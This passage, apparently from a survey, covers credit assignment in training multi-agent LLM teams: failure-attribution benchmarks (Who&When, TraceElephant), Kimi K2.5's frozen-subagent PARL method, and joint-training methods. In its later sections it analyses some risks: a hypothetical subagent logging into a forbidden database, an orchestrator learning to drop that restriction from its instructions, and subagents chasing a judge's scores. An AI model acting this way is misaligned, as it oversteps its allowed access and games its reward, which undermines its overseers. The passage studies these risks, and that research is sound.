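| The same agent corrected it | 34 |
| The same agent found another way to do the task | 23 |
| Another agent repaired it | 4 |

The 36 interventions by an orchestrator or planner are clear cases of misplaced credit under a shared reward. In one run of Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs several specialised agents, an attempt to extract information from a video failed. The orchestrator replanned the subtask and gave it to the web-browsing agent, which succeeded. The failed attempt would have earned the same reward as the successful one. In the 51 cases without a repair, an error remained in the team's working material but the final answer was right.

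These figures don't show how often an orchestrator discards a wrong report from a subagent, because none of the five audits counts those cases separately. Most would fall in the first row, mixed with retries and coincidences. The sample is also a poor match for current orchestrated teams. Only 52 of the 258 successful runs come from Magentic-One, while 100 come from MathChat, a system for solving problems in conversation. Most of the teams used older models such as GPT-4o.

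In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted errors into six kinds of team workflow, including a hierarchical one, and compared each run with a matching run without the error. They note that agents can adopt or correct an error in different ways and still produce the same final score. Researchers can use this method to trace how a known error spreads, but not to measure how often agents make such errors on their own.

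Gemini's flags were reasonably reliable. Two people reviewed 73 of them from 45 traces, and both accepted 64. They also found 21 faults in these traces that Gemini had missed, although both reviewers found only five of these. When three other models judged a different sample of 90 traces, at least two of them agreed with 69% of Gemini's flags. Most of the disagreement concerned where one error ends and the next begins.

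Teams also create a problem for graders that single agents don't, because agents write about each other's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a three-agent team that plans trips. In the factory example, the orchestrator might write that the Birch subagent's date of 1982 is wrong. A judge that only looks for statements that contradict the facts could find "1982" in the message and count it as the orchestrator's error.

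To test whether the faults affected the outcome, Huang and colleagues restarted runs from the faulty step, once with the step unchanged and once with it corrected. They did this for 50 successful and 50 failed runs in each of seven combinations of system and benchmark. In the originally successful runs, the correction changed the success rate by between −6 and +4 percentage points. In the failed runs, the success rate was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the correction than with a plain restart in four of the seven combinations, and the other three showed no clear benefit. So broadly similar faults can affect the outcome in some runs but not in others.

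Some successes were also fragile. When Magentic-One restarted from the faulty step of a successful run with nothing changed, it succeeded again only 36.7% of the time. Training on the original scores alone would have rewarded all of the original successful runs equally.

Huang and colleagues then added a penalty for these faults to GRPO, so that training could reward some successful runs more than others. Accuracy rose in six of seven configurations, but the fault penalty per task fell in only three.

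## Finding the faulty agent and step in failed runs (Who&When)

A team can also fail when most of its agents did good work. If the factory team answers "Cedar, 1968" only because the Birch subagent misread 1962 as 1982, a shared reward penalises every agent. Locating the misreading would let the trainer penalise that step alone. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure.

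### The earliest decisive error

Who&When, released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark for this task. It consists of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the earliest decisive error. CaptainAgent, a system that assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the runs, and Magentic-One produced the other 58. The Magentic-One runs average 29 steps, compared with 9 for CaptainAgent.

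An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with all earlier steps unchanged and the later steps continuing from the corrected one. If $R(\tau)$ is the outcome reward of a run $\tau$, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with an error at step $t$ corrected, the earliest decisive error is at step

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : R(\tau) = 0 \text{ and } R(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}.$$

In the factory example, this is the step where the Birch subagent misread the year. The orchestrator later relied on 1982, but under the rule the agent that introduced the error is at fault. The annotators worked from logs, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened after a correction.

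### Three ways to ask a model

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log and have it name the agent and the step. Step-by-step prompting shows the model the log in order and stops at the first step the model labels as the error, so a false alarm ends the search early. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the model would reach an error at step 20 only 38% of the time. In binary search, the model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. A 32-step log takes five choices, and if each is right 90% of the time, all five are right 59% of the time.

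The first results were poor. *DoVer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given the whole log, named the right agent in 54.3% of the CaptainAgent runs but the right step in only 12.5%. Picking a step at random would have been right 19.1% of the time. On the longer Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o named the right agent 55.2% of the time and the right step 5.3%.

Some of the errors came from miscounting steps. Adding step numbers to the log improved accuracy substantially in the *DoVer* experiments, although even GPT-5 with extra guidance found the exact step only about 20% of the time. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer model, GLM-5.2. Given the whole log, it found the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. An error of one step can matter a great deal in training, because the next step often belongs to a different agent.

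### Following an error from agent to agent

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first works out which steps depend on which. Some links follow from the system's conventions, such as those between a tool request and its result. A model adds others where it finds one step using the content of another. DeFA then lists suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. Finally, it picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

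In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps, found that the retrieved table contained the missing film, and correctly identified step 16 as the error. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links from the final judgement, exact-step accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

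A link shows where an agent's information came from, but not whether the agent copied a wrong figure or misread a right one. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks how each agent used what it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of American presidents, but the next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. BLADE selects up to two likely sources for each step, then checks whether the agent used them faithfully, misread them, accepted them without checking, repeated an earlier error or repaired one. It can still pick any step in the run as the faulty one in its final judgement. Links alone gave mixed results, but adding these checks raised exact-step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested them separately.

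Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current commercial models with plain prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table compares the three studies on Who&When. For BLADE and the commercial models, it shows the average of the results for the two groups of runs, weighted by group size.

| Method | Model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
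| Whole log, plain prompt (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Qwen3.8-Max | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 48.9% |
| BLADE | Jev, which gives probabilities for fixed answers | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.9% | 47.3% |
| Plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 71.4% | 46.2% |

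The best commercial models, given a plain prompt, perform almost as well as the specialised methods. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 91 runs, so sampling error alone is about five points and the order of the top six rows means little.

All the methods find the exact step less often in long runs. BLADE finds it in 54.0% of the CaptainAgent runs but 31.0% of the longer Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 5 finds it in 50.8% and 35.7%, even though it names the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One runs. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA with GLM-5.2 finds the exact step 17.2% of the time. Kimi K2.5's teams can take 1,500 steps, more than ten times the upper end of that range.

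Models may also contain more information about the error than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. It found the exact faulty step in 47.6% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, the classifier was trained on Who&When's own labels, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as using information already in the model.

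### What the agents received

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If the Birch subagent reports 1982, it may have misread the annual report, or the orchestrator may have asked about the wrong kind of factory. A reader can't tell which without seeing the assignment the subagent received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not make a reliable attribution from such logs.

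The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. It records each agent's prompt, the messages it could see, its tools and its settings. With this information, a model that could search the trace identified the right agent 66% of the time and the exact step 30% of the time. With outputs alone, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Allowing the method to rerun the system from a suspected step raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

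Chen and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between full and partial traces is more informative than the scores. The gap is also encouraging for training, because developers run the teams they train and can record everything each agent receives.

### Making failures with a known cause

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute. *AgenTracer* (2025) labeled more than 2,000 errors automatically, by correcting steps in failed runs and inserting errors into successful ones. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the second method on a larger scale. It replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted one realistic error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, *Who&When Pro* kept a run only if its outcome changed from success to failure. The resulting dataset has 12,326 failures, each with a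 known agent, step and type of error.

The discarded runs would be valuable for studying masked faults, because they show teams succeeding despite an error. Suppose three subagents, each right 80% of the time, decide by majority vote. If a researcher takes a successful run and makes one correct subagent wrong, the team will still succeed if all three had been right, which is the case in 57% of successful runs. A team that needs all three to be right would never succeed after this change. Failures from either team would appear in Who&When Pro as the same kind of record, a failure with one known cause, so only the number of discarded runs would reveal the difference. The benchmark's abstract and dataset card do not give that number.

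Chance can also change the outcome, because the agents regenerate the rest of the run after the inserted error. When Huang and colleagues restarted successful Magentic-One runs without changing anything, most of them failed. Some of the failures in Who&When Pro may therefore have happened without the inserted error. To rule this out, a researcher would need to continue each run from the same point without the error and compare the success rates.

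The inserted errors in Who&When Pro are also easier to find than the natural ones in Who&When. Given the whole log and a plain prompt, GLM-5.2 finds the exact step in 69.7% of a sample of text runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. DeFA raises the Who&When Pro figure to 80.3% and names the right agent in 85.4% of runs. In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, a decision that BLADE flags as introducing an error is the decisive one 59.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% in Who&When.

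The way researchers insert an error can reveal its location. Magentic-One keeps a separate record of the orchestrator's instructions, and in 636 of 811 Who&When Pro runs (78%), the inserted error was the only message that differed from this record. A program could find these errors just by comparing the messages with the record. Guo and colleagues removed these clues before testing BLADE, which then found the exact step in 80.9% of the runs.

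Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *CatchBench*, where a simple check for traces of editing found every fault they had planted. They also left Who&When Pro out of their benchmark, partly because several of its failures may start from the same successful run, with no shared identifier to link them. The 12,326 failures may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent failures would.

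### When two faults combine

Suppose the Alder subagent wrongly reports 1960 and the Cedar subagent wrongly reports 1961. The team answers "Alder, 1960". Correcting only Alder's date would change the answer to "Cedar, 1961", and correcting only Cedar's date would leave it unchanged. Neither correction alone would make the answer correct, so the run has no decisive error, even though both subagents were wrong.

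Failed runs that no single correction would fix are common when success depends on every subagent. If three subagents must all be right, and each is right 80% of the time, 21% of failed runs contain at least two errors. With ten subagents, the figure is 70%.

Majority voting creates a different difficulty, because a team of three never fails with exactly one decisive error. In 92% of its failures, exactly two subagents are wrong, and correcting either would make the run succeed. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the benchmark's rule selects whichever comes first in the log, even if the subagents worked at the same time. In the other 8%, all three are wrong, so correcting one would not change the outcome and no error is decisive.

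Researchers have found similar ambiguity in real runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, and that benchmarks that accept only one answer per failure have made models look worse at attribution than they are. Human experts also disagree. Before discussion, TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

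Blame also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the orchestrator had been told to check every date and let 1982 through, blame would fall on the orchestrator under their definition and on the Birch subagent under Who&When's rule. Agents often miss such chances to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A trainer might reasonably want to correct both the agent that made the mistake and the agent that should have caught it, but a single label can name only one.

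### Blame as a training signal

Even an unreliable judge could assign blame more accurately than a shared reward does. Suppose one of four agents caused a failure, and the judge names that agent 72% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The faulty agent is then penalised 72% of the time and each of the others about 9% of the time, whereas a shared reward penalises all four every time. The judge's random mistakes would average out over many runs. Judging is also cheap, since BLADE processed 1,228 runs for about $1.90.

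However, judges make some mistakes systematically. In Magentic-One, most decisive errors occur early, when the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. Chen and colleagues' method found only 8% of the errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. A trainer using this method would rarely penalise a bad plan and often penalise the steps after it. More runs would not remove this bias, which would also affect rewards that depend on finding the first error in a run.

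Sometimes no agent is to blame for a failed run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reports that 12 of 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent had causes other than the agent's behaviour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 45% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the run. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. An agent may have made a mistake earlier in some of these runs, but a judge that must always blame an agent will sometimes penalise one for a software fault.

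Deng and colleagues tested a less direct use of blame with Trace2Skill, a tool that studies past runs and rewrites an agent's written instructions without changing the model. When they replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's, accuracy on 100 spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across four settings. So attribution can be useful well before it is reliable, at least when a tool combines lessons from many runs before changing anything. The result is weaker evidence for using each verdict directly as a reward.

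Who&When contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to study faults masked by a correct final answer. An error is decisive only if correcting it would turn a failure into a success, so a successful run cannot contain one, even if its agents broke rules. For example, if the Birch subagent gets the right year from the forbidden database and the run succeeds, there is no failure to attribute. Tests on failed runs also do not measure how often a method would blame an agent that did nothing wrong in a successful run.

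Adding successful runs does not solve this if the trainer assumes they contain no errors. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* presents a method that learns patterns of normal work from 103 successful runs, then looks for unusual steps in failed ones. The audit of teams found local errors in just over half of successful runs, so a method trained this way could learn to treat the most common errors as normal.

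## Training the orchestrator while the subagents stay fixed (Kimi K2.5)

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), in which the orchestrator learns from the outcome of each run while the subagents stay fixed. Because training never changes the subagents, the trainer doesn't need to find the faulty one. *Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for this choice. The first is that credit is ambiguous, since a correct answer "does not guarantee flawless subagent execution". The second is that training all the agents at once is unstable, because an orchestrator that has adapted to its subagents may soon be working with subagents that behave differently.

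### Subagents as part of the environment

The subagents run on checkpoints, which are frozen copies of the model that Moonshot saved partway through training. The orchestrator sends a subagent an assignment and gets back a report, much as it sends a search engine a query and gets back results. PARL treats both the report and the search results as observations, which are text that the orchestrator reads and responds to but that training does not try to make more or less likely.

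This follows from the mathematics of policy gradients. The probability of a run $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of everything in it, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_{\text{orchestrator's tokens}} \log \pi_\theta \;+ \sum_{\text{subagents' tokens}} \log \pi_{\text{frozen}} \;+\; \log P(\text{tool results}).$$

Only the first sum depends on $\theta$, the parameters that the trainer adjusts. The subagents' tokens therefore add no terms to the gradient, even though they affect the reward.

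As in GRPO, all the orchestrator's tokens in a run get the same advantage, but Moonshot's method doesn't divide it by the standard deviation. If two of eight runs of the factory question are right, and the reward depends only on the answer, every token the orchestrator wrote gets +0.75 in the right runs and −0.25 in the wrong ones. The method skips a token if its probability has shifted too far since the model generated the run.

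Freezing the subagents reduces the number of steps that share the reward. According to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps in tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, while each subagent could take 100. With ten subagents, a run could contain up to 1,015 steps. If training used similar limits, PARL would have to assign credit to only 15 of them.

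To save compute, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. The orchestrator's environment therefore changed, but not after every update. Starting with error-prone subagents may teach the orchestrator to duplicate or check work that better ones would get right the first time. Zhang labels the schedule "frozen-then-joint", but the K2.5 report describes no stage in which the orchestrator and subagents learn together.

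### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

An orchestrator trained only on final answers may stop delegating before it has learned to delegate well, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. Suppose early in training it answers 50% of questions correctly when it works alone and 40% when it delegates, because its assignments are vague and it mixes up the subagents' reports. Training then makes delegation rarer, which leaves fewer delegated runs to learn from. The orchestrator may settle on working alone even if skilled delegation would have reached 70%.

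PARL counters it by adding two terms to the reward for a task $x$ and a solution $y$:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on the share of subagents that finish their assignments. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two terms. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result.

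In the example, a bonus of 0.2 for delegating would raise the average reward of a delegated run from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator would keep delegating and could improve with practice. The bonus also helps when all eight runs in a group give a wrong answer. Outcome rewards alone would then provide no training signal, but if four of the runs delegated, the bonus gives those four an advantage of +0.1 and the others −0.1. However, the +0.1 goes to every token the orchestrator wrote in those four runs, including the wrong answer.

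A reward for starting subagents also encourages the orchestrator to start them for no good reason, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term is meant to prevent this, because an orchestrator that launches twenty subagents on impossible or badly defined tasks will have a low finish rate. But the term doesn't penalize pointless tasks that are easy to finish, such as having twenty subagents each confirm that Birch is a manufacturer.

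Moonshot reduces both weights to zero during training, so that the final policy is optimized for the task itself. If the 0.2 bonus were permanent, the orchestrator would learn to delegate even where this lowered its success rate from 90% to 75%, because its average reward would still rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Once the bonus is gone, the orchestrator benefits from delegating only where this raises its success rate. In the first example it does, provided that the orchestrator has learned to reach 70% by then.

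The K2.5 report describes the two extra terms in words but does not give their formulas, the starting weights or the schedule for reducing them. Zhang notes that the full algorithm is not public, which makes the method hard to reproduce.

### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also changed how it measures the length of a run. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work in parallel. A stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so the number of critical steps in a run of $T$ stages is

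$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right),$$

where $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$.

Suppose the Alder, Birch and Cedar subagents need 10, 12 and 40 steps. If they work in parallel, the stage takes 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps. The table compares this with other ways to organize the work.

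| Arrangement | All steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three subagents, one after another | 65 | 65 |
| Three subagents in parallel | 63 | 41 |
| The 40-step task split into two of 20 | 63 | 21 |
| The same split, plus five idle subagents with one step each | 68 | 21 |

Splitting the longest task nearly halves the critical steps, but splitting either of the shorter ones would not reduce them. The five idle subagents don't change the count, so adding them neither helps nor hurts the orchestrator.

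Moonshot limits the number of critical steps in a run during both training and evaluation. With a limit of 50, the three subagents in the example could finish in parallel but not one after another. The outcome reward therefore favours parallel work even after the bonuses are gone. In its announcement, Moonshot describes the limit as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical.

The training tasks also encourage parallel work. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that call for searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning before combining them, and it added tasks such as analysing long documents and downloading many files. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to complete them within the limit. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. This would be expected if the orchestrator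 was learning to delegate well, but a reward for using subagents would also increase parallel work by itself. It would help to know how much of the increase came after the bonuses ended.

The number of critical steps measures delay, not the total amount of work. If the orchestrator assigned ten subagents to every question instead of one, the count would barely change, but the system would use about ten times as much compute. The K2.5 report mentions a separate reward for using fewer tokens, which would discourage this if it also counted the subagents' tokens.

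The extra cost can be large. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without parallel subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the score only slightly but increased the cost severalfold. They helped much more on one hard task, rebuilding a database tool. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests for that task alone and 77% with subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two points. An orchestrator needs to learn when delegation is worth the extra cost, but critical steps do not include that cost.

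### Results against a single agent

Moonshot calls an orchestrator and its subagents a swarm, and it compared the trained swarm with K2.5 working alone. WideSearch tasks require collecting large sets of facts. The benchmark's item-level F1 score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found. Moonshot's in-house benchmark covers wide web searches, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts.

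| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, single agent clears its history when full | 74.9% | – |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Better memory management can match most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain over the plain single agent on BrowseComp. In the first row, the single agent fails the task if it runs out of context. When Moonshot let it discard its history and continue (second row), its accuracy rose to 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm's. The single agent on WideSearch could not discard its history, so part of the swarm's six-point gain there may also come from its extra context windows. The in-house tasks favour parallel work by design.

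The swarm was also faster. On WideSearch, it reached a given F1 score 3 to 4.5 times as quickly as the single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. According to the announcement, this comparison counts critical steps, which Moonshot translates into a reduction in running time of up to 4.5 times. The swarm probably does save a lot of time, but critical steps are also the measure its training was built around.

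None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PARL. A swarm whose orchestrator had no PARL training might also beat a single agent, since it would have the same extra context windows and ability to work in parallel. Moonshot would need to run the same swarm before and after PARL training to measure what the training contributed. It would also need to train a second swarm in which the subagents learn, using the same tasks and similar compute, to test whether freezing them was the right choice. The report includes neither test. Freezing may well lead to "more robust convergence", as the report claims, but the published results don't directly support this.

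### What freezing leaves unsolved

Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for users, compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players. It claims that once the subagents are frozen, all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's decisions. This is true of the training update, which changes only the orchestrator, but whether a run succeeds or fails also depends on the subagents.

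Freezing the subagents keeps their abilities constant, but their outputs still vary at random from run to run, so the orchestrator's reward remains noisy. Suppose the orchestrator writes three perfect assignments, and each frozen subagent is right 80% of the time. If all three must be right, the team still fails in 48.8% of runs, and each failure trains the orchestrator to make those perfect assignments less often.

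The noise averages out, as it does with any shared reward, so the orchestrator learns which assignments work best with these particular subagents. If asking for a quotation from the source raised each subagent's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the team's success rate would rise from 51.2% to 72.9%, and the orchestrator could learn to ask for quotations.

The orchestrator could also learn to compensate for weak subagents. If it assigned three to each company and took the majority answer, the team would succeed 71.9% of the time, assuming independent errors, but it would need nine subagents instead of three. Copies of one checkpoint are likely to misread the same table in the same way, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Training the subagents to be right 90% of the time would achieve slightly more with only three subagents, but PARL keeps them fixed. This is the main argument for joint training,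 even though it brings back the credit assignment problem.

PARL also does not distinguish between the orchestrator's individual decisions. Suppose the orchestrator divides the factory question sensibly, accepts the Alder subagent's unsupported guess of 1975 and then correctly answers "Birch, 1962". All three decisions get the same positive advantage. Zhang describes critical steps as a form of credit for the orchestrator, but the count is a single total for the run, so it cannot distinguish between decisions either. The count also cannot show whether delegating was better than working alone on a particular question, which requires a different kind of comparison.

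As described, the finish term rewards completing subtasks, whatever the quality of the results. The K2.5 report refers to the "successful completion" of subtasks, but it calls the term a finish rate and gives no test of whether a subagent's report is correct. The Alder subagent that guesses 1975 and a Birch subagent that misreads 1962 as 1982 have both finished, while a subagent that reports it could not find the date might count as unfinished. As long as the term has any weight, it gives the orchestrator an incentive to choose assignments that are easy to finish over those that produce reliable information.

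By contrast, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier checks each subagent's report before the orchestrator sees it. The report must cover the assignment and support its findings with evidence. If it fails, the subagent gets feedback and has to do more research or revise. This check should stop the guess of 1975, which has no source, but it would catch the misread date only if the verifier compared the report with the source.

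PARL never updates the subagents, so if the Birch subagent logs into the forbidden database, training does not reinforce that behaviour in the subagent. Training can still teach the orchestrator to give instructions that lead to the login. If the subagent logs in when its assignment omits the restriction, and the team succeeds more often as a result, the orchestrator learns to omit the restriction. A developer who audits only the subagents could miss this, because the fault is then in the wording of the instructions rather than the subagent's behaviour.

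It is also unclear whether the subagents stay fixed after training. The K2.5 report describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based". If this means they run on the finished model, they share the orchestrator's parameters, and training the orchestrator has changed them too. Their behaviour could then have improved or worsened without any reward measuring it.

### The K2.6 and K3 swarms

Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot's help pages describe the same training method for both. The page from the K2.6 period again describes frozen subagents, a three-part reward and the gradual reduction of the two extra terms. A later version of the page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, states that K3 now powers the swarm and that reinforcement learning improves only the orchestrator.

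These pages are weak evidence of how Moonshot trained the newer models, because Moonshot may have reused the training description from one model to the next. Both pages repeat the 4.5-times speed-up reported for K2.5, and both give the same BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. Those scores are far below the ones in the K2.5 report, and neither page gives the test conditions.

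The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, but not PARL. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the full report, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, then trained a single model to imitate them. If so, K3 may have learned to orchestrate partly by imitating a teacher, even if PARL trained that teacher.

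K3 also needs a swarm less on some tasks. In its launch post, Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with a one-million-token context window and no memory management, apparently as a single agent. That is 12 points higher than the K2.5 swarm, whose agents had windows about a quarter as large. Much of the improvement must come from a stronger model, but a larger window also removes one of the main reasons to divide a search among subagents.

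## Training all the agents together (M-GRPO, Dr. MAS and WideSeek-R1)

Moonshot froze K2.5's subagents because it expected joint training to be unstable and to make it harder to tell which agent deserved credit. Other groups have trained the orchestrator and subagents together, and the agent teams improved. Joint training includes the subagents' tokens in the gradient, so a subagent can learn to read tables more carefully, which it cannot do under PARL. But it can also pick up bad habits from runs that succeeded in spite of them.

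### One advantage for every agent (WideSeek-R1)

The simplest method gives every token of every agent the same GRPO advantage. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) used it to train a team for questions with long tabular answers, such as a list of New Zealand's national parks with the area and founding year of each. The orchestrator's only tool starts up to ten subagents at once. The subagents do all the searching, and the orchestrator can start another batch once they report back. One small model, Qwen3-4B, plays every role, with different instructions for each.

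WideSeek-R1 bases its reward mainly on the item F1 score, so a partly correct table earns partial credit. In large teams, this makes each subagent's effect on the reward much easier to estimate. Suppose twenty subagents each supply a twentieth of the table, and each is right 80% of the time. If the reward is the share of the table that is correct, it takes about 21 runs for the typical error in one subagent's estimated effect to shrink to the size of the effect itself, compared with about 88 if only a perfect table earns a reward.

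The trainer averages over each agent's tokens and then over the agents in a run, so a run with twenty subagents has no more weight than a run with two. According to Xu and colleagues, orchestrators trained without this step commonly keep starting subagents even when doing so doesn't improve the answer.

They tested one agent and a team on WideSearch, before and after training on the same data (item F1):

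| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 28.1% |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 31.2% | 40.0% |

Training added 8.8 points to the team and 8.0 to the single agent, so most of the trained team's lead comes from having a team. The trained team also averaged 91 turns per question, compared with 7 for the trained single agent, which was allowed 50. The team got the whole table right in only 0.4% of attempts.

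To find out which role's training helped, Xu and colleagues put the untrained model back into one role at a time. Using the trained model in either role alone raised item F1 by a similar amount, and using it in both worked best. Trained subagents helped more than a trained orchestrator in getting complete rows right. This suggests that freezing the subagents loses a good part of the possible gain, although an orchestrator trained with frozen subagents might have learned to compensate for them.

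### Separate baselines and uneven numbers of calls (M-GRPO)

WideSeek-R1 uses one model and one baseline. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains separate models for the orchestrator and the subagent, both starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its method, M-GRPO, compares the orchestrator's reward with its average over eight runs of the same question, and each subagent call's reward with the average over all subagent calls in those runs.

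The number of subagent calls varies between runs, but the training software works best with fixed-size batches. M-GRPO therefore gives each run eight places for subagent calls, chosen to cover about 99% of runs. If a run has two calls, the trainer fills the other six places with random copies of them, so it uses each call four times on average. If a run has more than eight, the trainer drops the extra calls at random. Every run then counts equally in the subagent's baseline, but the copies add no new information.

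The subagent's reward depends only partly on the team's final answer, which has a weight of 0.4. Valid formatting has a weight of 0.1, and an AI judge's assessment of the subagent's own work has a weight of 0.5. If the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, a good report in a failed run earns 0.6 and a bad report in a successful run earns 0.5. A shared reward would rank them the other way round. Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial because too much weight on the final answer makes the gradient noisy, while too much on the judge encourages subagents to seek high scores from it without helping the team.

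Hong and colleagues compared joint training with training only the orchestrator and with training a single agent that had the subagent's tools. Joint training earned the highest rewards, followed by orchestrator-only training and then the single agent. It also beat orchestrator-only training throughout the training run on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores. The comparison supports training the subagents, but not necessarily training them on the shared outcome, because half of their reward came from the judge.

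### Why one baseline can destabilise training (Dr. MAS)

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why different agents may need separate baselines even when they receive the same reward. Suppose six of eight runs of the factory question get the right answer. The orchestrator acts once in each run. It calls a search agent once in each successful run but three times in each failed one, because it keeps looking when it can't find the answer.

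With a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, GRPO again gives every step an advantage of +0.58 in a successful run and −1.73 in a failed one. These advantages average to zero for the orchestrator. But half of the search agent's twelve calls occur in failed runs, so its average advantage is −0.58, which makes even an ordinary search look worse than the baseline.

Dr. MAS calculates a mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ from the steps that agent $k$ took, then uses

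$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The search agent's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its calls now get an advantage of +1 in successful runs and −1 in failed ones. The orchestrator's advantages don't change.

Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from a correction term that they found to be small, one team-wide baseline multiplies the average squared size of an agent's gradient by

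$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

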